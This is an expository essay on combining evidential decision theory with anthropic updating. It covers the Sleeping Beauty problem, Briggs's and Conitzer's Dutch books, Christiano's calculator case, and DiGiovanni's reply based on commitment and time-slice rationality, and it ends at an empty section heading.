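# Anthropically updating evidential decision theory: the double-counting and Dutch book objections and DiGiovanni's defence

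## Evidential decision theory and anthropic updating

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on your performing it, or in other words the one that would be the best news. Anthropic updating means changing your credence (your degree of belief) in a hypothesis about the world based on how common observations like yours would be if it were true. There is a good case for EDT in ordinary choice problems and for anthropic updating in puzzles that involve no choice. But an agent who holds both views will accept some sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

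A common response to the double-counting and Dutch book objections is to give up either evidential decision theory or anthropic updating. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues against this in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay for the web forum LessWrong written, according to its text, in February 2024.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Most of the argument uses one thought experiment, the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday; if it lands tails, they wake her on both Monday and Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows the plan in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

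Thirders answer 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment a hundred times, about fifty wakings would follow heads and about a hundred would follow tails. Elga also argued for 1/3 without appealing to repeated runs. If the coin lands tails, Monday and Tuesday look exactly alike to Beauty, so she should give them equal credence. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday either way and could wait until that night to toss the fair coin. So Monday-with-heads, Monday-with-tails and Tuesday-with-tails are equally likely, and each gets 1/3.

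Halfers say Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes. David Lewis argued that she has no reason to change her credence, because she was sure on Sunday that she would wake at least once. He gave Monday-with-heads 1/2 and the two tails wakings 1/4 each. Awkwardly, if Beauty then learns that it is Monday, ordinary conditioning raises her credence in heads to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, even if the coin has not yet been tossed. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping her credence at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday.

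Philosophers have not settled the matter. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, describes the thirder position as dominant but defends halfing, including its implication that Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Zhang objects that Elga's argument tacitly adds information, because a Beauty who knows that the toss is still to come knows something that the original Beauty does not.

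### What Beauty counts when she bets

EDT's main rival is causal decision theory (CDT), on which you should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore whatever the act merely indicates. For Beauty, the theories differ on whether, when she decides on one waking, she should also count the same decision on her other waking. She has exactly the same information on both days and, as Briggs (2009) points out in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, presumably the same dispositions. So if she accepts a bet now, she can be confident that she accepts it on the other day too. Her choice today does not cause the other choice but is very good evidence of it, so she should count both under EDT and only today's under CDT.

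Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, turn this into a definition. When considering a departure from her plan, a CDT agent imagines departing only at the present point, while an EDT agent imagines departing at every point, past or future, that she cannot tell apart from the present one.

Suppose that at each waking a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins her \$10 if the coin landed heads and loses her \$10 if it landed tails, and suppose that her credence in heads is 1/2. If she follows EDT, she reckons that under tails she takes the bet twice:

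$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10 - \tfrac12 \cdot 20 = -5.$$

So she refuses. If she follows CDT, she treats the other day's decision as settled, whatever it is. Any loss on that day is there whether she accepts now or not, and it drops out of the comparison:

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10 - \tfrac12 \cdot 10 = 0.$$

She is indifferent, and an extra cent would make her accept. The two Beauties have the same credence about the coin but bet differently, so you cannot infer an EDT agent's credence directly from her betting odds.

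For the EDT halfer to break even, the prize for heads would have to be \$20. A CDT thirder would want the same \$20, because 1/3 · 20 = 2/3 · 10. This is no accident. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, explains that the EDT halfer multiplies the payoff in each world by her number of wakings there, while the CDT thirder multiplies the probability of the world by the same number. In either case she accepts a bet when

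$$\sum_w P(w)\, N(w)\, X(w) > 0,$$

where $P(w)$ is her credence in world $w$ before the experiment, $N(w)$ her number of wakings in it and $X(w)$ the payoff per waking. (This assumes that she has the same information at every waking.) A thirder who follows EDT multiplies in both places, and that is where the trouble with bets comes from.

### Three rules for updating

"Halfer" and "thirder" are names for answers to a single problem, but a general view about belief needs a rule. DiGiovanni compares three rules for how likely you were to have your evidence given some world, where a "world" is a full description of the objective facts that leaves out which of the people in it is you. If you also knew which person you were, the likelihood would be 1 if that person has your evidence and 0 otherwise. The rules differ in how they set the likelihood when you don't know this.

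Let $n(w)$ be the number of observers in world $w$, and let $k(w)$ be the number of them who have your evidence $x$. "Observer" here means an observer-moment, somebody at an instant, so that Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday count as two. The likelihoods are then:

- Self-indication assumption (SIA): proportional to $k(w)$. The more observers a world has in your situation, the more you favour it.
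- Self-sampling assumption with the maximal reference class (max-RC-SSA): $k(w)/n(w)$. You reason as if you were a random draw from all the observer-moments in the world, so what matters is the share of them who have your evidence.
- Self-sampling assumption with the minimal reference class (min-RC-SSA): 1 if $k(w) > 0$, otherwise 0. You are a draw only from those who have your evidence anyway, so the draw can't miss. All you do is rule out worlds where nobody has it.

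To get your new credence in a world, multiply your prior credence by the likelihood and rescale so that everything adds up to 1.

In Beauty's case $k$ is 1 under heads and 2 under tails. SIA therefore yields 1/3 for heads and min-RC-SSA yields 1/2. For max-RC-SSA the answer depends on who else is around. If Beauty's wakings are the only observer-moments there are, the shares are 1/1 and 2/2, and her credence stays at 1/2. Now add $m$ other observer-moments to both worlds, none of them in her situation. The shares become $1/(1+m)$ and $2/(2+m)$, and her credence in heads becomes

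$$\frac{2+m}{4+3m}.$$

With $m = 2$ that is 2/5, and with $m = 100$ it is about 0.336. In a world as crowded as ours, followers of max-RC-SSA are thirders for practical purposes, though for a different reason than followers of SIA.

Small changes to the story reveal further differences between the rules. One is to tell Beauty that it is Monday. Another is Michael Titelbaum's Technicolor Beauty, in which a second fair coin decides whether she sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. Her credence in heads under each rule is as follows, with each waking counted as one observer-moment.

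| Beauty's situation | SIA | max-RC-SSA | min-RC-SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, no other observer-moments | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Awake, two other observer-moments in each world | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Knows it is Monday, no other observer-moments | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Sees red paper, no other observer-moments | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the Monday row, max-RC-SSA gives Lewis's 2/3 and min-RC-SSA gives the double halfer's 1/2. In the red paper case, there are four equally likely worlds before the experiment, two for each result of the original coin. Seeing red paper rules out only the world with heads and blue paper on Monday, because under tails she sees both colours. Only one of the remaining three is a heads world, so a follower of min-RC-SSA drops to 1/3 credence in heads after seeing a colour that has nothing to do with the original coin. Conitzer notes that a halfer who weights each world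 by the share of its wakings with red paper stays at 1/2. Briggs objects to halfing that only rules worlds out because it is sensitive to irrelevant details like this.

People also use these rules on larger questions. DiGiovanni's example is the Doomsday argument, which asks how likely early human extinction is, given that you are the Nth human ever born. Suppose you initially think it equally likely that 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and you treat each human as one observer. Exactly one person is the Nth in either case, so under SIA and min-RC-SSA the two hypotheses remain equally likely. Under max-RC-SSA, you are a thousand times more likely to have that birth rank if only 200 billion humans ever live, so your odds of early extinction rise by that factor.

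### Acting on the update or on the prior

How to form beliefs is one question. What to maximise, given your beliefs, is another, and writers on this subject often run them together.

An updateful EDT agent maximises expected utility ex interim, that is, at the moment of choice and with the evidence in hand. An updateless EDT agent follows the policy that is best ex ante, as judged by a prior from before the evidence arrived, whatever she has since observed. Write $L(w)$ for the likelihood from whichever update rule she holds, and $U(w,a)$ for the total payoff in world $w$ if everyone with her evidence does $a$. Provided that the act is not itself evidence about which world is actual, the updateful agent picks the act that maximises

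$$\sum_w P(w)\, L(w)\, U(w,a),$$

up to a constant that does not affect the ranking. The updateless agent picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_w P(w)\, U(w,\pi).$$

The second sum does not contain $L(w)$, so whether an updateless Beauty is a thirder or a halfer when she wakes makes no difference to what she does. Offered the \$10 bet, she values the policy of accepting at 1/2 · 10 − 1/2 · 20 = −5 and refuses. DiGiovanni reserves "EDT" for the updateful version because only in that version does the update rule affect decisions.

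The updateless calculation is the same one that the EDT halfer made. EDT with min-RC-SSA coincides with updateless EDT in the original Sleeping Beauty problem, because $L(w)$ is 1 in both worlds, but the two differ once the evidence rules out a world. In Counterfactual Mugging, for example, a stranger who predicts people reliably tosses a fair coin. On tails, the stranger asks you for \$100. On heads, you get \$1,000, but only if the stranger predicts that you would have paid on tails. You see tails. If nobody sees tails in the heads world, min-RC-SSA eliminates that world, and an updateful EDT agent keeps the \$100. An updateless agent still gives the heads world its prior weight, so she values the policy of paying at 1/2 · 1,000 − 1/2 · 100 = \$450 and pays.

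Even when the evidence rules out nothing, the two can differ, because an updateless agent chooses a whole policy at once. Tewolde and colleagues give an example with a forgetful player who faces two kinds of decision point. At one kind she chooses among L, C and R, and at the other between X and Y. She may randomise, and her expected utility at the outset is

$$5\,P(L)\,P(R)\,P(X) + P(R)\,P(Y).$$

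Suppose she plans to play R and Y, which is worth 1. She can't do better than R while Y is fixed, because the first term is then zero, and she can't do better than Y while R is certain, because P(L) is then zero. An EDT agent with the authors' "generalized double halving", which amounts to min-RC-SSA, has no reason to change her choice at either point, since in their model a change at one kind of point is no evidence of a change at the other. Yet mixing L and R evenly and then playing X is worth 5/4. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the best policy is always stable for such an agent, but R and Y is stable too, and here she is stuck with it.

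Some writers prefer to avoid credences altogether. Stuart Armstrong holds that a few principles of decision settle the variants of Sleeping Beauty once the decision problem is fully specified. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects instead to the assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets, and argues that her best betting strategy is the same before the experiment and on waking. DiGiovanni keeps both expected utility and the idea that an agent first forms beliefs and then acts on them.

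DiGiovanni defends updateful EDT together with either SIA or max-RC-SSA, and he thinks the results should also hold for other reference classes larger than the minimal one. Max-RC-SSA matters here because a bookmaker can Dutch-book its followers too, though with a different set-up from the one that works against SIA. DiGiovanni does not claim to know which rule is correct. He offers an epistemic argument for updating, finds max-RC-SSA somewhat more compelling than SIA, and admits to some sympathy for min-RC-SSA. He denies that bad results with EDT show that the update was a mistake.

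## Two objections from betting

The objections to combining EDT with anthropic updating use betting examples. In some, a bookmaker can offer the agent a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. In others, she stakes far more on a belief than her evidence seems to warrant. Both problems arise because she counts the same copies of herself twice. The arithmetic is simplest in a Dutch book that Briggs constructed for Sleeping Beauty.

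### Briggs's Dutch book

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a version of Briggs's bets in which a bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. Let $e$ be a small sum in dollars.

- The Sunday bet wins $15+2e$ on heads and loses $15-e$ on tails.
- The waking bet loses $20-e$ on heads and wins $5+e$ on tails.

On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, so the first bet is worth $3e/2$ to her and she takes it. When she wakes, a thirder who follows EDT gives heads 1/3. She also reckons that under tails she takes the bet on both days, so she doubles the winnings:

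$$\tfrac13(-20+e) + \tfrac23\cdot 2\cdot(5+e) = \tfrac{5e}{3}.$$

This is positive, so she takes the waking bet too. Her net result is $(15+2e)-(20-e) = -5+3e$ if the coin landed heads and $-(15-e)+2(5+e) = -5+3e$ if it landed tails. With $e$ at \$1, for example, she wins \$17 and loses \$19 on heads, or loses \$14 and wins \$6 twice on tails, so she is \$2 poorer either way.

The loss comes from the waking bet. Judged on Sunday, a policy of accepting it is worth $\tfrac12(-20+e)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(5+e)$, an average loss of nearly \$5. The Sunday bet only spreads that loss evenly over heads and tails. Foreseeing this doesn't help Beauty, because if she will take the waking bet anyway, the Sunday bet still raises her average payoff by $3e/2$. She would do better to bind herself on Sunday to refuse the waking bet, an option central to DiGiovanni's reply, but here she decides on each bet as it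 comes.

A proper Dutch book must not rely on information that Beauty lacks, because a bookmaker who knows more than she does could take money from her whatever she believed. Conitzer discusses an attempt that fails for this reason. A Sunday bet wins \$15 on heads and loses \$15 on tails, and a Monday bet loses \$20 on heads and wins \$10 on tails. A thirder seems bound to lose \$5. But if the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Mondays, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If he offers it on Tuesday as well, she comes out \$5 ahead on tails. Briggs's version cuts the tails prize to about \$5, so she wins only \$10 over two wakings. An agent who counted that prize once would turn the bet down. The bookmaker in this version needs no information that Beauty lacks, and could even sleep, wake and forget along with her.

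The same bets can also Dutch-book a follower of max-RC-SSA if there are other observers. If each world contains three other observer-moments, none of them in Beauty's situation, her credence in heads on waking is 5/13. With $e$ at \$1, the waking bet's expected value under EDT is $\tfrac{5}{13}(-19)+\tfrac{8}{13}(12) = \tfrac{1}{13}$, so she accepts it. With no other observers, she has the halfer's credence of 1/2 and refuses.

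### Which beliefs go with which decision theory

Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays \$1 if the coin landed heads. The highest price she would pay, in dollars, is her betting probability for heads.

| Agent | Credence in heads | Weight on the tails payoff (heads = 1) | Probability of heads at which she bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| CDT thirder | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 |
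| EDT halfer | 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| EDT thirder | 1/3 | 4 | 1/5 |
| Best policy judged on Sunday (ex ante optimum) | 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 |

The best policy gives the tails payoff a weight of 2, one for each waking. The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer also give it a weight of 2, though in different ways. The EDT thirder doubles the weight twice, to 4, and the CDT halfer leaves it at 1.

A bookmaker can exploit any departure from 1/3. Let a waking bet pay $X_H$ on heads and $X_T$ per waking on tails, with losses negative. Judged on Sunday, the bet is good if $X_H + 2X_T > 0$. If Beauty would accept a bet with a negative sum, the bookmaker can add a Sunday bet that is slightly better than fair and shifts money between heads and tails so that she loses either way. Briggs's waking bet has a sum of about −20 + 10 = −10. Christopher Hitchcock had earlier found the reverse version, which works against CDT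 halfers. Leaving out the small sweeteners, his waking bet is the \$10 bet on heads that the EDT halfer turned down earlier, with a sum of 10 − 20 = −10, and his Sunday bet loses \$15 on heads and wins \$15 on tails. A CDT halfer takes both and loses \$5 for certain.

If Beauty bets at 1/3, the bookmaker can't guarantee her a loss. Every waking bet she accepts has $X_H + 2X_T > 0$, and the heads and tails payoffs of every Sunday bet she accepts also have a positive sum. Her total on heads plus her total on tails is therefore positive, so they can't both be losses. Briggs proves this for any number of worlds and wakings by imagining a second agent who bets only once in each world, with payoffs multiplied by the number of Beauty's wakings there. A 1973 theorem by Paul Teller shows that this agent can't be Dutch-booked if she updates by ordinary conditioning. Any Dutch book against Beauty would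 also work against this agent, so Beauty can't be Dutch-booked either. The proof assumes that Beauty acts the same way at wakings she can't tell apart, that taking a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that a bet has no effects beyond its payoff.

Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers, which leaves open which pair is right. Someone who is sure of EDT can use the result to argue for halfing, and someone who is sure of thirding can use it to argue for CDT. Zhang makes the first argument, claiming that CDT is the wrong theory for Beauty's situation and that thirders are therefore open to a Dutch book.

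*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) extends the CDT part of the result from bets to "additive" games, in which Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows later, and the payoffs from her separate choices add up. A CDT thirder gets the highest expected payout, as judged beforehand, in every such game, but a CDT halfer falls short of it in some.

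Outside additive games, CDT can go wrong even without a wrong credence. One of Conitzer's examples has no coin. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets \$200 if she never presses Right, \$300 if she does so once, nothing if twice and \$100 if three times. Suppose she follows CDT and is sure that she does the same thing on the other two days. Pressing Right today then gains her \$100 whether she presses Left or Right on those days, so she presses Right every day and collects \$100. Under EDT she presses Left every day and collects \$200. Halfers and thirders agree about this game, so a wrong credence can't explain the poor result. More generally, Tewolde and colleagues find that any plan that is stable for an EDT agent with their version of halving is also stable for a CDT agent with their version of thirding, but some plans are stable only for the CDT agent.

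Abramowitz thinks no sensible bettor would take such bets without asking what fraction of her wealth was at stake, and so has Beauty maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected dollars. Abramowitz proves that no Dutch book then works against a thirder, and constructs one that works against a halfer. But this Beauty assesses each waking's bet on its own, as a CDT agent does. Growth rates add across bets once you take logarithms, so the weights in the table apply to them too. An EDT thirder who maximised growth would still give tails a weight of 4, and a bookmaker could still exploit her.

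### Christiano's calculator

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a case that, unlike those so far, needs neither memory loss nor worlds with different numbers of wakings. You give probability 50% to a mathematical statement X, such as that one large number is a quadratic residue modulo another. You check X on a calculator that gives the wrong answer at random 1% of the time, and it outputs "true". Someone offers you a bet that wins \$1 if X is true and loses \$1,000 if it is false. The bet looks terrible, since a single bettor who is 99% confident in X values it at 0.99 − 10 = −\$9.01.

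Christiano makes four assumptions:

- You have impartial values, so you care about the total winnings of all your copies and not about which of them wins.
- The universe is so big that many copies of you, say $N$, face exactly this decision.
- You treat uncertainty about mathematics like uncertainty about anything else.
- You first update on what you see and then choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your taking it.

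If X is true, 0.99$N$ copies saw the answer "true", and if you bet, they all bet and win. If X is false, only 0.01$N$ copies saw it, and they all bet and lose. So you value the bet at

$$0.99\cdot 0.99N - 0.01\cdot 0.01N\cdot 1000 \approx +0.88N$$

and accept. Judged before anyone looked at a calculator, the same policy is worth

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.99N - \tfrac12\cdot 0.01N\cdot 1000 \approx -4.5N.$$

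You would risk up to \$9,801 to win \$1, as if you were 99.99% sure of X, whereas an ordinary bettor with 99% confidence would risk at most \$99.

Christiano thinks you have updated on the calculator's answer twice, first when you formed your belief about X and again when you worked out how many copies would be betting with you if X were true. He thinks the second update is inseparable from EDT, at least for someone who cares about all the copies. He would therefore drop the first and use prior probabilities in the calculation, because he thinks updating is justified only by the bets it leads to.

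Dropping the first step leads to an odd belief. With enough copies, some see "true" whether or not X is true, so under min-RC-SSA, seeing "true" rules out neither X nor its negation. A follower of that rule refuses the bet, as Christiano thinks she should, but she must also keep her credence in X at 50% after a 99% reliable calculator shows "true".

DiGiovanni describes the double-counting objection as being that the agent accepts bets at odds that don't match her epistemic odds. Taken literally, this would also count against the EDT halfer, whose credence in heads is 1/2 but who bets at 1/3. The stronger objection is that the copies as a group expect to lose money. A bookmaker can also make their loss certain, and in this sense the double-counting and Dutch book objections are the same. Before the copies use their calculators, he offers each of them a bet that loses \$5 if X is true and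 wins \$5.10 if it is false. At 50% this looks like a small gain, so they all accept. After the second round of bets, the group is down about \$4$N$ if X is true and \$4.90$N$ if it is false.

Some commenters on Christiano's post defended the double count. One proposed a variant in which all $N$ copies bet if you do, each on whatever answer their calculator gave. Then 0.99$N$ of them win \$1 and 0.01$N$ lose \$1,000 whether or not X is true. The total is −\$9.01$N$, so an updating EDT agent refuses. In the original case, the commenter argued, the bet really is better, because none of your copies can lose if X is true. Another commenter thought that anyone who cares about their copies should also count those who saw "false", since their situation mirrors yours.

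This repair works when the bookmaker makes the mirror-image offer to the copies who saw "false", because the number of bettors is then $N$ in both worlds. If he approaches only those who saw "true", the copies who saw "false" neither win nor lose anything, and including them in the count changes nothing. The policy still loses 4.5$N$ on average. (Yet another comment was that identical reinforcement learners with an impartial reward would learn the same mistake if each round made the offer only to those who saw one randomly chosen answer, since more of them are there to learn from the wins than from the losses.)

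### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Counting copies who have seen something different can also make matters worse. In Conitzer's variant of Sleeping Beauty, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin determines whether her Monday room is white or black. A second determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The four possible worlds are equally likely.

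Before the experiment, the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins 22 if the second coin lands on "grey" and loses 20 if it lands on "opposite". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers another bet, which loses 24 on "grey" and wins 9 on "opposite". If she accepts every bet, her results are as follows.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
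|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. She can rule out only the last world. In each of the other three, exactly one of her two wakings is in a white room, so SIA, max-RC-SSA and min-RC-SSA all give each of them 1/3. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that the second coin landed on "opposite" with probability 2/3. Under EDT she takes her choice as evidence of what she does in the black room, and so she counts a gain of 18 in the two "opposite" worlds:

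$$\tfrac23\cdot 18 - \tfrac13\cdot 24 = 4.$$

She accepts, and by symmetry she would accept in a black room. She also took the first bet because it was worth 1 to her, so she loses 2 for certain. A CDT agent counts only the bet in front of her, values it at $\tfrac23\cdot 9 - \tfrac13\cdot 24 = -2$, and refuses.

The second bet is again the mistake. Judged beforehand, the policy of accepting it is worth $\tfrac12\cdot 18 - \tfrac12\cdot 24 = -3$. In the white room, Beauty considers what she does in black rooms, but only in the worlds she hasn't ruled out. The world she has ruled out is the only one in which accepting in a black room loses money.

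Briggs's proof doesn't protect the EDT halfer here because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. The proof could be extended by counting, in each world, only the wakings at which she has her present information (one white waking in each of the three remaining worlds), but only if her winnings or losses in black rooms were the same whether she accepts or refuses, so that they cancel. They aren't the same if her choice in the white room is evidence about her choice in the black room. Conitzer explains the failure from the point of view of a CDT thirder, who thinks that EDT overcounts the effects of an act and that halfing undercounts worlds with several indistinguishable wakings. On this view, the two errors cancel exactly in the original problem. Here, the white and black rooms are alike enough for the first error to occur, but Beauty can tell them apart, so the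 second doesn't occur to offset it.

An EDT agent could avoid the sure loss by denying that her choices in the two rooms are correlated. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If you see Kim being kind to someone standing on her left, you become more confident that she would be kind to someone on her right, unless you know of a relevant difference between the two sides. The colour of a room seems just as irrelevant to a bet whose terms are the same in both. Conitzer needs only one version of the story in which EDT leads to a sure loss. So although the correlation would disappear if a brain scan had shown that Beauty uses separate circuits for decisions in white and black rooms, the story could instead include a scan showing that colour has no influence on her decisions.

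The correlation doesn't have to be perfect either. Conitzer points out that the Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms, and in fact a much weaker correlation is enough. Let $d$ be the amount by which accepting in one room, compared with refusing, raises her probability of accepting in the other. The second bet is then worth $\tfrac23\cdot 9(1+d) - \tfrac13\cdot 24 = 6d - 2$, so she accepts it whenever $d$ is above 1/3.

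The sure loss doesn't depend on memory loss. Conitzer replaces the one forgetful Beauty with two who think alike and bet from a joint account that both want to maximise. One wakes only if there is a white room and the other only if there is a black one. The first bet becomes two bets of half the size, and the pair loses 2 for certain. Conitzer grants that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality for two agents than for one, since rational players can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But unlike those players, the two Beauties want the same thing.

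Since nobody disputes the credences in this case, Conitzer blames EDT. A commenter on Christiano's post instead concludes from it that an EDT agent shouldn't update on observations at all, even to rule out worlds. DiGiovanni uses it to argue that sure losses give someone who keeps EDT no reason to prefer min-RC-SSA to the other two rules, because agents who follow min-RC-SSA can suffer them too.

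## The reply that sure losses can be avoided by commitment

DiGiovanni's answer to the Dutch book starts from the definition of EDT, which ranks the acts available when you choose. Committing to a policy can be one of those acts, so *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* splits Briggs's story into two cases. In one, Beauty can commit on Sunday to accept only some of the bets. In the other she can't, and she decides about the second bet when she wakes.

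### Binding on Sunday

On Sunday a follower of SIA still gives heads 1/2, and she can compare whole policies at that credence.

| Policy | Value on Sunday | With $e$ at \$1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Sunday bet only | $1.5e$ | \$1.50 |
| Waking bets only | $-5+1.5e$ | −\$3.50 |
| Both | $-5+3e$ | −\$2.00 |

EDT tells her to commit to the Sunday bet only. DiGiovanni concludes that it is false that such an agent will predictably get exploited.

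That is right if commitment costs nothing. But Beauty would pay up to $5-1.5e$ for it, and a bookmaker can charge her. With $e$ at 10 cents, the waking bets cost her \$4.85 on average, so she would pay \$4 on Sunday for a guarantee that he won't offer them. She is then \$4 poorer however the coin lands, even though he has made no bets. An EDT halfer would pay nothing for the guarantee, because she would refuse the waking bet anyway.

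Resolving on Sunday to refuse is not enough either. DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that an intention, unlike a commitment, leaves your later self with a decision to make. His example is Transparent Newcomb. A predictor fills a large box with \$1 million only if she predicts that you will leave a small box of money beside it, and you can see into both boxes before choosing. You would benefit from binding yourself in advance to leave the small box. But once you see what is in the boxes, taking both gets you more, even if you earlier intended to leave the small one. Resolutions to go to the gym or keep a friend's secret often work, but DiGiovanni thinks this is because your later self has its own reasons to keep them, such as avoiding a bad conscience.

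Guilt could protect Beauty too. If breaking her resolution feels as bad each time as losing $c$ dollars, she accepts the waking bet only when $c$ is less than $e$. But the bookmaker can multiply all the stakes by a thousand, and her guilt probably won't grow in proportion.

In the second case, she isn't bound by a commitment. When she wakes, she assigns heads a probability of 1/3 and finds the waking bet worth $5e/3$. DiGiovanni sees no reason why she shouldn't take it, whatever she did on Sunday. The two bets together guarantee a loss, but on his view it doesn't follow that the second decision was a mistake. He compares this to the view that you should commit to paying in Counterfactual Mugging if you get the chance, but shouldn't pay if you were "born into" the problem.

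### Dynamic consistency

One objection is that Beauty doesn't really hold the update rule if she commits to betting as though she had never updated. The objector also demands dynamic consistency, meaning that she should act on SIA when uncommitted only if she would also act on it when she could commit.

DiGiovanni replies that this objection wrongly requires Beauty's act at each moment to be the best of those she could have chosen from if she had never committed. EDT requires only that she choose the best act actually available to her. If she has bound herself to refuse the waking bet, she has no decision to make about it. She still assigns heads a credence of 1/3 and will act on that credence in any choice she has left.

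I think this answers the charge of inconsistency, but on Sunday she still wants to commit herself in advance. She wants to prevent a bet, not a belief. A CDT thirder will have the same credence on waking but feels no need to commit, since she values the waking bet at about −\$3.33 and will refuse it. So the wish to commit doesn't show that the updating, rather than EDT, is at fault.

DiGiovanni cites as a precedent the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", the view that requirements of rationality apply to you at a moment and never to you as a whole over time. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Hedden argues that your options at any moment are just the decisions you can make then, so a sequence of actions isn't an option and can't be something you rationally ought not to do.

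One of Hedden's cases, adapted from Derek Parfit, is about a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He can sign a contract now that will give \$50,000 of a later inheritance to the left, and at 60 he will be able to give \$50,000 to the right. At each age he prefers to donate, whatever he does at the other age. But at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, because they cancel out. If he can bind his later self and knows it, he ought to, and he is irrational if he signs the contract but leaves the later decision open. If he can't, or wrongly thinks he can, both donations may come from rational decisions. Hedden compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people.

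Beauty's bets have the same structure. On Sunday and on waking, she thinks the bet she is offered is worth taking whatever she does about the other, but at both times she would rather refuse both than take both. Unlike the prisoners, her two selves want the same thing, as Conitzer's pair did, but they have different evidence. DiGiovanni thinks this difference is enough for the comparison with the prisoners to hold, because none of your selves at different times has a privileged epistemic standpoint.

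Accepting time-slice rationality means giving up the diachronic Dutch book argument for ordinary conditioning, which philosophers such as David Lewis have made. *Time-slice rationality* (2015) proposes replacing conditioning with a rule about what to believe given your current evidence. DiGiovanni finds it intuitive to maximise expected value using updated beliefs and doesn't rely on Dutch books to justify this. Critics object that if rationality concerns only single moments, someone who deliberately discards evidence overnight may do nothing irrational, as long as their beliefs each day fit the evidence they still have.

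Hedden thinks some preferences that lead to sure losses, such as intransitive ones, may well be irrational for other reasons. By the same reasoning, the Dutch book doesn't settle whether SIA is a good rule.

### Deciding from the prior

A more direct objection is what DiGiovanni calls normative updatelessness, the bedrock principle that your choices ought to be optimal ex ante. He answers that once you have left the ex ante perspective without having made a commitment, he sees no motivation for deciding as if you were still in it, since the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

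This reply works better for Counterfactual Mugging than for Beauty. In Counterfactual Mugging, an updateless agent who has seen tails pays for the sake of a world she knows isn't real. When Beauty wakes, she doesn't know which world is actual. She has to weight each by how likely it is to be actual, which depends on whether waking is evidence for tails. If it isn't, her mistake is in what she believes, and she would be making it even if nobody had offered her a bet. DiGiovanni makes this point in a footnote, where he says that doubting that she has reason to think tails likelier "requires a separate argument". He grants that he can't show that someone who finds updatelessness obvious is wrong, but thinks the Dutch book was supposed to give the rest of us a reason to agree.

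Some defenders of updateless decision theory do offer a reason. They think EDT takes too narrow a view of decision problems. EDT advises someone who has certain beliefs and certain acts open to her. The defenders instead treat a decision problem as a whole set-up in which you can test any decision procedure, perhaps consulting it at several points. In Briggs's set-up, the procedure "EDT with SIA" gets $-5+3e$ every time, and "EDT with min-RC-SSA" averages $1.5e$.

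They add a fairness condition. A procedure shouldn't be faulted for bad results when it was given false beliefs, so its beliefs should be calibrated, meaning that they match what happens when the procedure runs. For Beauty, either credence can pass a calibration test, depending on whether you count runs or wakings, but the payoffs are the same either way.

DiGiovanni would say that this is the wrong comparison for someone who has already woken up. A policy that does best on average does best by the prior, and insisting on that standard assumes updatelessness from the start. The defenders also have an argument that I find harder to dismiss. Something is a single agent because its many decisions serve common purposes, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against each other. Advice does so if it takes Beauty to $-5+3e$ when, on Sunday and on waking, she would prefer zero. Someone who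 follows Hedden can accept this account of agency but deny that rationality requires such unity.

Defenders of updatelessness acknowledge that it has its own drawbacks. EDT requires only an agent's present beliefs, whereas updatelessness also requires a prior, and a real agent may have no obvious one. The view may also permit updating, since an agent who cares only about what happens in the actual world, whichever that is, could reasonably refuse to pay in Counterfactual Mugging.

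### Which prior to freeze

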